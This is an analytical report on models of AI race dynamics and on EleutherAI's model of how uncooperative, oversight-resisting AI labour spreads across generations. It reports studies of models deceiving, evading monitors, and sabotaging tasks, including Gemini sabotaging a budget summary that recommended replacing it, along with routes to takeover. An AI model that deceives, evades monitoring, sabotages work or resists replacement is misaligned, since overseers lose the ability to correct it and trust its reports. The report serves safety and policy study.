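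The leader also has to be willing to wait. The teams in Intelligence Rising weren't, and Tan expects the pressure to return near the end, when a rival that sees the leader about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own. Hidden misalignment can undermine even a sincere plan to wait, because a leader whose tests find no problems will see little reason to spend two more years on safety, especially if each month of delay lets its rival catch up.

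## Gan's model: the risk of catastrophe at racing speed and under a common rule

In the main scenario of Gan's model, three companies race from AI that can do all of their coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. This takes them 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Under a common rule that holds all three to the same slower pace, it takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%.

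### How capability and safety knowledge grow

The two milestones and the 18 months between them come from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Capability, F, is 0 at the first milestone and 1 at the second.

Each company's computing power, K, doubles every six months. A racing company spends 50% of it on capability research, 5% on safety research and the other 45% on serving customers. If x is the share for capability research, capability grows at a rate of

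dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

The factor φ(F) rises tenfold between the milestones because better AI speeds up research. Speed grows with the square root of computing power, so a company needs four times the computing power to double its speed. At racing speed, capability reaches the halfway point after about 15 months and covers the second half in three months.

A company that halves its research share arrives only four months later, after 22 months instead of 18, because its computing power keeps growing and it reaches each stage with more chips.

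Safety knowledge, S, grows by 0.086 a month when a company devotes 5% of its computing power to safety. Half of this growth needs none of that computing power, and the other half rises with the square root of the share devoted to safety. Gan assumes that a month of safety research adds as much knowledge at the start of the period as at the end, when researchers have far more advanced systems to study.

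### Running a system and training the next one

The hazard, or rate of catastrophe per month, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The first term, h(F), is state hazard, the danger of running a system of capability F, which builds up for as long as the system is in use. The second term is step hazard, the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. It builds up with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both. A year of safety research at the usual rate adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard to 36% of what it would have been.

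At racing speed, state hazard and step hazard each contribute half of the total hazard. Three quarters of it falls in the second half of the capability range, which a racing company crosses in its last three months.

Delay gives companies more safety knowledge by the time they reach each level of capability, but they also spend longer running dangerous systems. For companies at racing speed, the knowledge gained in one more month lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.108, and the extra exposure adds back about 0.026. The net reduction, which Gan calls the value of a month, is 0.083 when calculated from unrounded values. It would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down would only add exposure and make catastrophe more likely.

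### What a month costs one company

Each company wants to maximise

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + Πp)

The first factor is the chance that no company causes a catastrophe, where H is the industry's cumulative hazard. The second factor discounts the payoff at a rate r until the company arrives at time T. B is the value of the company's business, Π is a commercial prize and p is the company's chance of winning it. A one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 2.5, so a company one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins the prize 55% of the time.

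Suppose that one of the three companies takes a month longer while its rivals carry on. Discounting costs it 0.25% of its expected payoff, and worse odds of winning cost it another 2.5%. In return, its delay removes only a third of the hazard that a month's delay by all three would remove. The month is worth taking only if the full reduction is at least three times 2.75%, which is about 8.3%. In symbols, with N companies and V as the value of a month, a company accepts the delay if

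V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where κ measures how much a head start matters and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. Here κ is 0.075 a month and π is 0.5.

Under a common rule, all three companies arrive a month later, their odds stay the same, and together they count the whole reduction in hazard. The delay is worthwhile if V is at least r, or 0.25%. These percentages are absolute amounts of cumulative hazard, so the delay must reduce hazard by at least 0.083 to be worthwhile for a racing company, but only by 0.0025 under a common rule.

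Instead of measuring κ, Gan assumed that racing companies put 50% of their computing power into research, then found the value of κ that would make them do so. The calibration therefore can't predict how fast companies will race. It does show that impatience and shared danger can't explain a race this fast, because together they account for only 0.75 of the 8.3 percentage points, and the contest must account for the rest.

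### What the rule changes

| Situation | Share of computing power for capability research | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three companies, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 | 53% |
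| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 | 81% |

After 69 months of doubling, each company has about 2,900 times as much computing power as it started with, so even a research share of 0.06% is more than its entire original supply. Gan assumes that companies would keep buying chips at this pace even while they barely use them to build better AI.

The slow path's timing is also odd, because in Gan's model about 64 of the 69 months fall in the first half of the capability range and only about five in the dangerous second half. The rule still works in the model because knowledge gained early protects later systems just as well as knowledge gained later. The AI Futures Project objects to limits that fix the research share because they gain most of their time while AI is still relatively weak. It argues that extra time is more useful later, when researchers have smarter systems to help them.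 A rule that tightened as capability grew might therefore need much less than 69 months.

The row with 12 months of delay may better show what the United States could do alone, because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. In Gan's model, a year of delay still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

Making the prize independent of speed would close 63 of the 69 percentage points of risk between racing and the common rule. If the contest continues but each company has to count all of the danger its own research creates, as perfect liability might make it do, research falls to 3.1% of computing power and the risk to 33%. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap if it is done first, but 39% if companies already count all of that danger. Much of the danger comes from the combination of the contest and the uncounted harm,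 because a company that bears only a third of its own hazard has a stronger reason to chase the prize.

### More companies, or one careful one

Each new competitor adds a rival to beat and leaves every company with a smaller share of the danger it creates. A company will accept a month's delay only if it reduces the hazard by at least 5.0% when there are two companies, 8.3% when there are three and 10.6% when there are four. These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each company brought its own fixed hazard instead, companies might do less research as their number grew, but Gan finds that total risk would still rise with each company added, from one to five.

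One company slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a rule that binds all three. If one company adopts the common rule's pace, its two rivals reduce their research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction achieved when the rule binds everyone. If one company makes a smaller cut to its research, to 10%, the risk is 68%, compared with 52% if all three do.

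When one of three companies slows a little, the other two also slow if the prize is worth more than three times a company's existing business, and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's scenario, the prize is worth exactly three times as much, the boundary between the two responses.

Publishing every capability finding immediately would work as well as the common rule. All companies would share one frontier, so none could get ahead. Each company's research would raise the danger and bring forward the arrival equally for all of them, so their incentives would match those of the industry as a whole. In practice, publication would fall short of this because even a short lag gives the publisher a head start, companies would want to keep some research private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

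### Safety budgets and the White House Accord

The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to spend around 25% of their computing power on safety research. In Gan's model, that requirement alone lowers the risk from 75% to 53.6%. Safer development makes speed less dangerous, so the companies raise the share they spend on advancing AI from 50% to 75%, which is all they have left. If they had stayed at 50%, the risk would be about 46%, so speeding up cancels about a quarter of the reduction. Under a common rule with the same safety budget, the risk is 4.1%.

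The proposal also reserves 70% of computing power for customers, which leaves 5% for capability research. With these shares, Gan's equations give a journey of 33 months and a risk of about 12%. The AI Futures Project expects some safety research to advance capability too, by as much as spending another 5% of computing power on capability research would. In that case the journey takes 28 months and the risk is about 19%. With the 5% limit on research but no increase in safety spending, the risk is 40%, so most of the benefit depends on combining the two requirements.

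The US government has so far chosen audits over speed limits. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called the one-page agreement "morally binding" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The companies committed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. They have agreed to hire the auditors by December 31 and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

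Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race. It doesn't limit research or set penalties, so each company gains as much from speed as before. Writing the four layers into law would make them binding but leave each company free to choose its pace. The audits could help if they made safety research more productive. A 25% improvement would lower the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the companies kept to their old speed, but they would speed up in response, raising the risk back to 66%.

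The conclusion about speed is more reliable than any conclusion about how much the accord would reduce risk, because Gan's equations leave out an auditor's main job, which is to find faults that a company has missed. In the ledger, audits would raise the shares of faults that developers catch and repair, which could reduce risk a great deal even if nobody slowed down. Companies don't have to publish the audit results, however, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether audits are having this effect.

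### Where the 75% comes from

In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project says it is "highly uncertain" about the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of alignment, then gives some numbers "for the sake of example". It supposes that outside assessors put the chance of irreversible AI takeover at 75% if companies go at full speed, and at about 40% if the government limits each company's risk. With three companies, that allows each a risk of roughly 1% a month.

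Gan uses the 75% to set the size of the hazard and the 40% to set the productivity of safety research. Gan treats the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, during which computing power stops growing and safety research continues, but the AI Futures Project had a different policy in mind. So Gan's answer to the most important question, how much a month of safety research helps, comes from a guess about a different policy. The 6% under the common rule extrapolates from that guess over years of delay. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a regulator who wants to guarantee both a ceiling on monthly hazard and a deadline for delay must first know how unproductive safety research could turn out to be.

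Gan also reports a version that starts from 25%, roughly the chance that a group of forecasters gave in 2022 for a misaligned AI takeover by 2100.

| | 75% at racing speed | 25% at racing speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Research share under the common rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |
| Reduction in hazard that a racing company requires for a month's delay | 8.3% | 1.7% |
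| The same, as a multiple of the common rule's requirement | 33 | 6.9 |
| Contest's share of the gap, averaged over both orders of removal | 65% | 44% |

The common rule still cuts the risk by more than four fifths, but the main cause of the risk changes. In the 25% version, companies bearing only part of the danger matters slightly more than the contest, so liability would look like a better remedy than it does at 75%.

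### Where the calibration breaks down

No value of κ makes companies choose a 50% research share when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. With so little danger to avoid, impatience and shared danger push companies past 50% even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5% to 10%. Unlike Gan's figure, these aren't conditional on a rapid transition to superhuman AI, but anyone who puts the conditional risk that low can't use this calibration.

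The fit also fails if progress between the milestones at full speed takes less than about 13 months. The same total danger is then spread over less time, so each extra month of exposure adds more risk. If progress takes nine months, companies that all spend 50% on research would each do better by almost stopping or by racing flat out. If κ stays at its original value, they race flat out, spending 95% on research, and face a 77% risk of catastrophe. The failure of the fit is therefore no reason to expect a slower race.

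There are two other limits. State hazard can't make up more than about 79% of the total, because above that, slowing down mostly prolongs the danger. The year's pause also has to bring the risk below about 49%. If it doesn't, safety research is too weak for companies at that speed to gain by slowing down. With safety research three quarters as productive as Gan assumes, companies race at 95% and the risk is 89%.

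### What the companies in the model know

Nobody in Gan's model learns from an incident. Safety knowledge grows at a steady rate set by the research budget, and the only event that can occur is the catastrophe. Real companies get warnings, and a serious accident could persuade them or a government to slow down, so the model may be too pessimistic on this point. However, it also assumes that companies know exactly how dangerous their systems are, which is much too optimistic.

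Suppose clean tests led them to see only about a fifth of the true cumulative hazard, so that a 75% risk looked like 25%. With κ unchanged, a month of delay at racing speed would seem to remove 1.7%, less than the 8.3% they require. So they would move to the maximum of 95% research, finish in under 15 months and face a true risk of 81%.

Gan also doesn't separate visible from hidden misalignment, so safety knowledge reduces every danger at the same rate. In the models of Canale and Clymer, safety work removes only the faults that developers can see. If a fifth of the hazard at racing speed came from hidden faults that safety research didn't reduce, Gan's equations would give a risk of about 35% at the common rule's pace, instead of 6%, because the companies would be exposed to those faults for 69 months. Slowing down would still be better than racing, but most of the remaining risk would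 come from hidden faults, and that part would grow with more delay.

### Restraint when rivals can respond

In Gan's model, each company chooses one research share and keeps it, so it can't reward a rival for slowing down or punish it for speeding up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two companies change speed at any moment. A safety threshold rises at a constant rate, g, measured as a fraction of full racing speed. There is no danger while the more advanced company is at or below the threshold, but when it is above, both companies face a hazard that can grow with the distance. A company's profits rise with its own capability at rate α and fall with its rival's at rate β.

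The companies can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing together along the threshold. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single rate that summarises how dangerous a race would be:

- below (1 − g)(α − β), lasting restraint is impossible because each company gains by racing whatever its rival does;
- between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing can each sustain themselves, depending on what each company expects of the other;
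- above (1 − g)α, pacing can sustain itself, but a race without any pauses can't, because even a company facing a relentless rival gains by holding back for a while.

In an invented example, a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50% a year when it races, its rival's progress lowers them at 45% a year, and safety advances at half of racing speed. Restraint is then impossible if the hazard above the threshold is less than 2.5% a year, and an unbroken race can't last if the hazard is more than 25%. Faster safety progress lowers both limits, which makes restraint easier. An agreement could help most between these limits, where both companies prefer pacing but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone.

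This is more hopeful than Gan's view that a voluntary pledge on speed wouldn't hold. The two results differ mainly because the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can see a rival speed up and respond. But if AI starts far beyond the safety threshold, waiting for safety to catch up isn't worth it to the companies, and they keep racing.

Restraint gets harder when companies can hide what they have built. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between when a company develops a system and when it deploys it and its rival finds out. A company that breaks the agreement can use that time to build a lead that its rival can never close. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough, and the less dangerous the race appears, the shorter the lag must be. With the figures above and a discount rate of 10% a year, the longest lag that pacing can survive is about three and a half months if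 the hazard is 3% a year, 16 months if it is 5%, and nearly four years if it is 10%.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR, working inside companies, could shorten the lag by reporting progress before deployment. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge can make a close race riskier, but the rivals in their model choose a safety level once and can't respond to each other's choices. The lag could be harder to shorten between countries. Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), argues that a pause shared by the United States and China would hold only while each country still had time to answer a secret advance by the other.

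All of this concerns hidden capability. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both companies can see the safety threshold, but hidden misalignment would make the threshold look higher than it is. Two companies could then keep their agreement, verify each other's progress every day, and still run systems above the true threshold.

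## EleutherAI's model: cooperative and uncooperative AI labour

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built its 2026 model around the possibility that an AI system with hidden misalignment makes its successor more misaligned. Gan's model and the race games leave this out, though a flawed system in them may still cause a catastrophe. EleutherAI's model divides the AI labour used to build new AI into cooperative and uncooperative pools, then tracks the uncooperative share as AI takes over the work from people. On the central estimates, the share starts at 5%, passes 10% when AI contributes about ten times as much to AI development as people do, and levels off near 25%.

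### Two pools of labour

The uncooperative share is the fraction of AI development labour that resists oversight and tends to make its successors do the same. One model can contribute both cooperative and uncooperative labour, because EleutherAI judges behaviour task by task. The average alignment of all this labour is one minus the uncooperative share.

New uncooperative labour can arise through leakage, when people or cooperative AI systems make a mistake in training and the next system learns behaviour that nobody wanted. It can also arise through self-propagation, when uncooperative labour shapes its successors, either deliberately or because new training pipelines reuse much of the old ones.

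People and cooperative AI systems meanwhile build monitoring that documents kinds of misbehaviour, and developers gradually fix the documented kinds. A fix such as patched training data reduces existing misbehaviour and stops new leakage of the same kind.

The model uses a single quantity, evasion, to represent everything that keeps monitoring from detecting misbehaviour. Uncooperative labour produces some of it, and the rest comes with growth, because an autonomous research organisation is much harder to check than an assistant doing a few small tasks.

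Each pool has an advantage over the other. Cooperative labour moves into the uncooperative pool and none moves back, but only the uncooperative pool is suppressed, by developers.

### The equations

| Symbol | Meaning | Central value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Uncooperative share of AI labour | 5% at the start |
| h | Human labour divided by AI labour | 5 at the start |
| k_c, k_h | Leakage from cooperative AI and from people | 0.062 each |
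| k_u | Self-propagation: how well uncooperative labour reproduces, compared with cooperative labour | 1 |
| b, s | Misbehaviour that developers have documented but not fixed (b), and have fixed (s) | Vary |
| e | Evasion | Varies |
| ρ | Repair rate | 1.27 |
| δ | Fraction of intercepted labour that goes to waste | 0.7 |
| c_m | Monitoring produced per unit of cooperative labour | About 1 |
| c_0 | Evasion that comes with each unit of growth | About 1 |
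| a | Evasion from a unit of uncooperative labour, compared with monitoring from a unit of cooperative labour | 2 |
| γ | Turnover of AI systems | 1.75 |

Before any repair, the output of uncooperative labour is leakage plus self-propagation:

G = k_c(1 − q) + k_h h + k_u q

Developers intercept a fraction f of it, the fraction of misbehaviour they have already fixed. What remains is

F_u = (1 − f)G, where f = s / (b + s + e)

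Some of the intercepted labour goes to waste, as when a filter throws away a suspicious answer. The rest becomes cooperative, as when retraining leaves a model just as capable but better behaved. Total output, from people and both pools, is therefore

F = 1 − q + h + k_u q − δfG

The uncooperative share moves towards its share of new output:

change in q = γ(F_u/F − q)

If 8% of new output is uncooperative and the existing share is 5%, the share rises. The remaining equations describe monitoring, repair, evasion and the shrinking role of people:

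change in b = c_m(1 − q + h)/F − ρb − b

change in s = ρb − s

change in e = c_0 + a c_m q/F − e

change in h = −h

Monitoring adds to b, and repair moves misbehaviour from b to s. The final terms −b, −s and −e appear because the model measures each stock per unit of AI labour. If AI labour doubles while monitoring stays constant, monitoring covers half as large a share of it. The full model can also represent people as better or worse than AI at monitoring, but the central estimate assumes they are equally good.

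### Growth as the clock

These changes are per unit of growth in AI labour, not per month. One unit is the time AI labour takes to multiply by e (about 2.72), or roughly 1.44 doublings.

EleutherAI chose this clock to avoid forecasting how fast AI will advance. Let Λ be the overall speed of AI development and A the total amount of AI labour. Leaving turnover aside, uncooperative labour grows at ΛAF_u and total AI labour at ΛAF. The uncooperative share, q, then changes at a rate of Λ(F_u − qF) per month, while the logarithm of AI labour grows at ΛF per month. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the change in q per unit increase in the logarithm of AI labour, F_u/F − q, which does not depend on Λ.

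A slow transition and a fast one therefore follow the same path at different speeds. The factor γ accounts for developers retiring old systems, which moves the existing share toward that of new output more quickly. γ affects how soon the share reaches its plateau, but not the plateau's height.

### The central path

AI labour starts at a fifth of human labour, so people do most of the work and account for most of the uncooperative output. Before repair, leakage contributes 0.37 to uncooperative output and self-propagation only 0.05. Developers intercept 28% of this uncooperative output, leaving 0.30 out of a total output of 5.92, or 5.1%, so the uncooperative share barely changes at first.

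As AI labour grows, leakage from AI systems replaces leakage from people at the same rate, which makes little difference. But people also dilute the effect of self-propagation, and this protection fades. AI labour catches up with human labour after 2.3 doublings, or about a year if it doubles every five months. In the equations, the uncooperative share is only 6% by then. It passes 10% about 1.4 years later, when AI labour is ten times human labour. It then rises slowly, passing 20% only when AI labour is thousands of times human labour, more than five years after the two were equal. Near the plateau, self-propagation accounts for 84% of uncooperative output before repair.

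In EleutherAI's model, nothing changes abruptly when AI labour overtakes human labour, or at any other point. EleutherAI takes this as a reason not to plan for a single handover that developers must reach in good condition. The smoothness comes partly from holding the parameters constant, since a sudden jump in leakage would cause a sudden failure.

EleutherAI also ran the model with hundreds of random combinations of seven uncertain parameters. In 35% of these combinations, the share stayed below 10% in the long run. Many failures happened faster than in the central path. Among runs that ended above 20%, half had crossed that level by the time AI labour was about ten times human labour. A quarter had crossed it within five months of AI labour matching human labour, while the slowest quarter took more than three years.

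The 35% depends on the ranges chosen. The self-propagation range was 0.85 to 1.35, and over most of it uncooperative labour reproduces better than cooperative labour. A range centred on 1 would probably have produced more good outcomes.

### Checking the plateau by hand

At the plateau, human labour is negligible and every rate of change is zero. Setting the changes in b and s to zero gives

b + s = c_m(1 − q)/F and s/(b + s) = ρ/(1 + ρ) = 0.56

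So developers have fixed 56% of the misbehaviour they have documented. Setting the change in e to zero gives e = c_0 + 2c_m q/F. The ratio of c_0 to c_m is about 1.01, so the share of misbehaviour that developers have documented is

(1 − q) / (1 + q + 1.01F)

Now try q = 0.25, with 0.96 as a first guess for F:

1. Developers have documented 0.75/(1.25 + 0.97), or 34%, of misbehaviour.
2. They have fixed 56% of that, so f is 0.19.
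3. Uncooperative output before repair is 0.062 × 0.75 + 0.25, or 0.297.
4. After repair, it is 0.81 × 0.297, or 0.240.
5. Total output is 1 − 0.7 × 0.19 × 0.297, or 0.96, which matches the guess.

The uncooperative share of new output is 0.240/0.96, or 25%. That equals the existing share, so the share stays there.

The same calculation for other values of q shows why the model takes so long to get there:

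| Existing uncooperative share | Misbehaviour fixed | Uncooperative share of new output |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 8.2% |
| 10% | 24% | 12.1% |
| 20% | 21% | 20.6% |
| 25% | 19% | 25.0% |
| 30% | 17% | 29.6% |

At 20%, new output is only slightly less cooperative than the labour already in use, so the uncooperative share rises slowly, and at 30% it is only slightly more cooperative, so the share falls slowly. Because the pull towards 25% is so weak, a small change in the parameters can move the plateau a long way or remove it. If self-propagation rises from 1 to 1.04, new output is always less cooperative than existing labour, and the uncooperative pool eventually takes over completely.

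### Where the numbers come from

EleutherAI sets the observed rate of misbehaviour at 2.5%. This is the only state of the system that has been measured directly. OpenAI's monitors, which read models' written reasoning in everyday use, found that deception rates fell from about 4.8% for o3 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) found that Google's Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated tasks that gave them an incentive for sabotage. These tasks were closer to AI development than most everyday use of OpenAI's models, but less realistic.

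EleutherAI estimates the true rate from the observed one by assuming that developers can see half of all misbehaviour. In experiments, monitors caught between 30% and 90% of agents with hidden side tasks, depending partly on whether they could read the agents' reasoning. In cybersecurity, organisations have detected about 43% of breaches themselves, with little change over a decade. The true rate is 5% if developers see half of misbehaviour, 8.3% if they see 30%, and 2.8% if they see 90%.

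Nobody has measured leakage. EleutherAI assumed that today's 5% is steady, then worked out how much leakage would keep it there. The result, 0.062, means that about 6% of the effort to produce cooperative AI accidentally produces uncooperative AI. EleutherAI applies this figure to both people and AI, although people have led most AI development so far.

The repair rate is better supported. Five of Anthropic's recent model reports each give results from one audit run on several generations of models, and scores for misaligned behaviour halved about every four months. Repair per unit of growth is the doubling time of AI labour divided by this half-life, which gives about 1.27 when AI labour doubles every five months. But the audit scores are ratings from 1 to 10, so they may not fall at the same rate as misbehaviour itself. The five-month doubling time is a compromise between OpenAI's revenue,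 which has been doubling about every seven months, and computing power multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, which has been doubling in about three and a half months or less.

EleutherAI chose the other values mostly by judgement. It assumes that uncooperative labour is twice as effective at evasion as cooperative labour is at monitoring, because an uncooperative system has more to lose from being caught, but it sees no strong reason why the multiple couldn't be 10. It sets c_0 so that monitoring would keep covering half of misbehaviour if uncooperative labour stayed rare. It starts with five units of human labour to one of AI labour, on the assumption that AI speeds up development by 20%. Anthropic's staff had reported a 50% speedup, but EleutherAI reduced this because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

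EleutherAI acknowledges that δ has the least evidence behind it, but its value matters little. If all intercepted labour became cooperative and none was wasted, the plateau would be about 19% instead of 25%.

The self-propagation parameter is a more serious weakness because the model is so sensitive to it. EleutherAI sets it to 1 partly because cooperative systems should be able to copy any successful strategy that uncooperative ones use to shape their successors. This argument supports roughly equal rates, but it can't establish whether the true value is below 1.04.

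### What keeps the share below 10%

Two of the changes that would bring the plateau below 10% depend mainly on how the world turns out. Leakage would have to be about half the central estimate, or self-propagation below about 0.7. EleutherAI sees no strong reason to expect uncooperative labour to be at such a disadvantage, since the model already accounts separately for developers' efforts to suppress it.

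Developers have more control over monitoring and repair. At an uncooperative share of 10%, they must fix about 38% of misbehaviour to keep the share from rising. This would take about three times as much monitoring for each unit of AI progress, or a repair rate about six times as high. Tripling monitoring raises the share of misbehaviour they document from about 43% to 70%, and they fix 56% of the documented misbehaviour. With six times the repair rate, they still document about 43% of misbehaviour but fix 88% of what they document.

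Faster repair alone can't lower the share much further. Even if developers fixed every documented problem instantly, about 55% of misbehaviour would remain undocumented and unfixed, and the share would settle at about 8%. Extra monitoring could lower the share more, but its effect is also limited. At the central repair rate, developers fix only 56% of what they document, so even if they documented all misbehaviour, the share would be about 5% under the equations.

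Combining more monitoring with faster repair is much easier to achieve than either change alone. By the same equations, 50% more monitoring and twice the repair rate would hold the share at about 10%.

Additional monitoring has to keep up with both deliberate evasion and the difficulty that growth creates. Near the plateau, growth accounts for about two thirds of evasion. If uncooperative labour became a third as good at evasion and nothing else changed, the plateau would fall only from 25% to about 20%.

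Based on these results, EleutherAI suggests roughly tripling investment in safety. This assumes that tripling the money would triple the monitoring. If returns diminish, as they often do in research, the increase would need to be larger.

### Whether the starting share matters

In this model, the effect of a less aligned starting population fades as AI labour grows. If 20% of AI labour is uncooperative at the start, instead of the central path's 5%, and nothing else changes, the uncooperative share falls to about 8% by the time AI labour equals human labour, because people still do most of the work until then and dilute the uncooperative labour. When AI labour reaches ten times human labour, the share is within about half a percentage point of the central path.

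For the same reason, starting with less uncooperative AI labour wouldn't prevent the bad outcome on the central path. Nor would having people make fewer mistakes or monitor more skilfully, because human labour shrinks to almost nothing compared with AI labour. The long-run outcome depends on how quickly uncooperative behaviour enters the AI workforce, how well it reproduces and how much of it developers fix.

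But today's share matters a great deal as evidence, because EleutherAI uses it to estimate leakage. If the true share today is 6.5% instead of 5%, leakage has to be about 30% higher to explain it, and the plateau disappears. If the true share is 2.5%, leakage is about half as high and the plateau falls just below 10%. Assuming developers see half of all misbehaviour, the observed rates in these two cases would be about 3.3% and 1.3%. Both are within the 1–5% that EleutherAI considers consistent with the data, so current measurements fit both a future with little uncooperative labour and one in which it takes over.

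In the model, low average alignment today therefore predicts later trouble well but does little to cause it. Removing misbehaviour from current systems would delay the trouble somewhat, but to change the long-run outcome, developers would also have to change whatever keeps producing the misbehaviour.

### What racing would change

The equations don't include competing developers, so applying them to a race is an inference, not one of EleutherAI's results. If a race doubles the speed of everything, including monitoring and repair, Λ doubles and cancels out as before, and the share follows the same path in half the time. People would have less time to notice and react, but the plateau would still be 25%.

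Repair may not speed up along with AI labour. Engineers have to trace a fault, change the training data and check the result, and some of this work takes a fixed number of weeks however fast AI labour grows. If a race shortens the doubling time of AI labour from five months to three, while misbehaviour still takes about four months to fall by half, the repair rate per unit of growth drops from 1.27 to 0.76. At 0.76, the only plateau in the equations is complete dominance by uncooperative labour.

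Slowing down has the opposite effect. If AI labour doubled every ten months and repair kept its present pace, the repair rate would be about 2.5 and the plateau about 15%. A common rule to slow down could therefore reduce hidden misalignment even if developers spent no more on safety, provided monitoring kept up with growth. The benefit here comes from more time to repair each generation, whereas in Gan's model it comes from accumulating safety knowledge before dangerous capabilities arrive.

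Racing companies may also move staff and computing power away from monitoring. Cutting monitoring per unit of growth by about a quarter is enough to remove the plateau at the central estimates. A company could make that cut without reducing its safety budget, by letting the budget grow more slowly than its AI workforce.

These thresholds are so close to the central estimates that their exact values mean little. The more reliable finding is that speed changes the model's outcome only when some part of safety work fails to keep pace.

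### What the model leaves out

In the equations, repair never suppresses cooperative labour by mistake. Real monitors raise false alarms, as the lie detectors in Hollinsworth and colleagues' work did, and these take time to investigate. The model may therefore understate the drawbacks of heavy monitoring.

Developers in the model also keep the same policies and spend the same fraction of their effort on safety, however much misbehaviour they see. In reality, a visible rise in misbehaviour could lead them to stop and fix the problem. But a large pool of uncooperative labour could also do things the equations leave out, such as sabotaging or taking over cooperative work. EleutherAI considers the model informative only while cooperative labour is a large majority. It treats any uncooperative share above 10% as a failure, without claiming to know whether 25% would differ much from 60%.

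Some kinds of uncooperative behaviour also spread better than others. Suppose half of it reproduces at a rate of 1.2 and half at 0.8. The average rate is 1, but after five generations the faster kind makes up 88% of the pool and the average has risen to 1.15, ignoring any new leakage. As in Clymer's drift simulations, selection favours whatever survives best. EleutherAI suggests dividing each pool into five groups that spread at different rates, but nobody has measured the many extra numbers this would require.

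Self-propagation may also vary over time, for instance if a new way to influence successors works until developers block it. EleutherAI added random variation to both self-propagation and leakage. Fewer runs then stayed below 10%, because good periods didn't fully undo the harm done in bad ones. The proportion fell from 35% to 25–29% with moderate variation and to 20–27% with strong variation.

### Constant leakage

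The model keeps leakage at 0.062 even when AI labour is thousands of times human labour. If more capable systems are harder to align, leakage should rise, as hidden failures do in Canale's toy model. EleutherAI gives a reason to expect this. An assistant that has to do well on a set of tests has little incentive to break other rules, but honesty or caution may hinder one that has to increase a company's market share.

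EleutherAI replies that the tests behind the current estimate already put models under conflicting incentives. More capable models might resolve these conflicts differently, but EleutherAI prefers a constant rate unless there is clear evidence of a change. That is a reasonable starting point, but the outcome is sensitive to it, since a 30% rise is enough to make the central path end in takeover. The random runs did include leakage as high as 0.95. The scenario *AI 2027* has misalignment rising sharply with one new generation instead of staying constant.

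Leakage could also fall if AI systems make fewer mistakes than people when they train their successors, or if alignment research finds a way to prevent whole classes of misbehaviour. The model includes finding and fixing faults after they appear, but it has no term for such a breakthrough.

### Treating all misbehaviour as self-propagating

EleutherAI counts all observed misbehaviour as self-propagating, even though some of it, such as a model lying about whether it finished a task, may have no effect on the next model. It acknowledges that this assumption isn't true today and uses it as a crude stand-in for a future in which misbehaviour spreads more effectively. If only a tenth of misbehaviour were self-propagating, the uncooperative share would end up at about 1.5%.

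The Gemini results behind the 2.5% suggest that the true fraction is currently small. Lindner and colleagues found that sabotage fell close to zero when tasks were more realistic and had fewer nudges to misbehave. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes one case in which Gemini had to summarise a budget that recommended replacing it. Removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights cut sabotage from 6.2% to 0.2%. Much of the misbehaviour came from role-playing or from being too eager to finish the task. A reaction that depends so heavily on one sentence seems unlikely to shape the next generation of models, though a model that misbehaves whenever a prompt contains the wrong phrase would still be a problem for its users.

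Experiments that train models on one another's outputs give a rough idea of how well traits survive. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, including misalignment and sycophancy, and then trained each generation on text from the previous one. When every generation started from a fresh copy of the original model, the trait usually persisted or faded. In one set of 270 trials that used free-form documents, it grew in only 12. Growth usually came with a loss of coherence, and some models that had learned to be superstitiously optimistic ended up writing almost only lucky emojis.

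When Roe and colleagues instead kept training the same model to prefer its own recent answers to the original model's, traits grew reliably, often with much less damage to coherence. Self-propagation may therefore depend on how developers train their systems, and continual training on a model's own preferred outputs could push it above 1.

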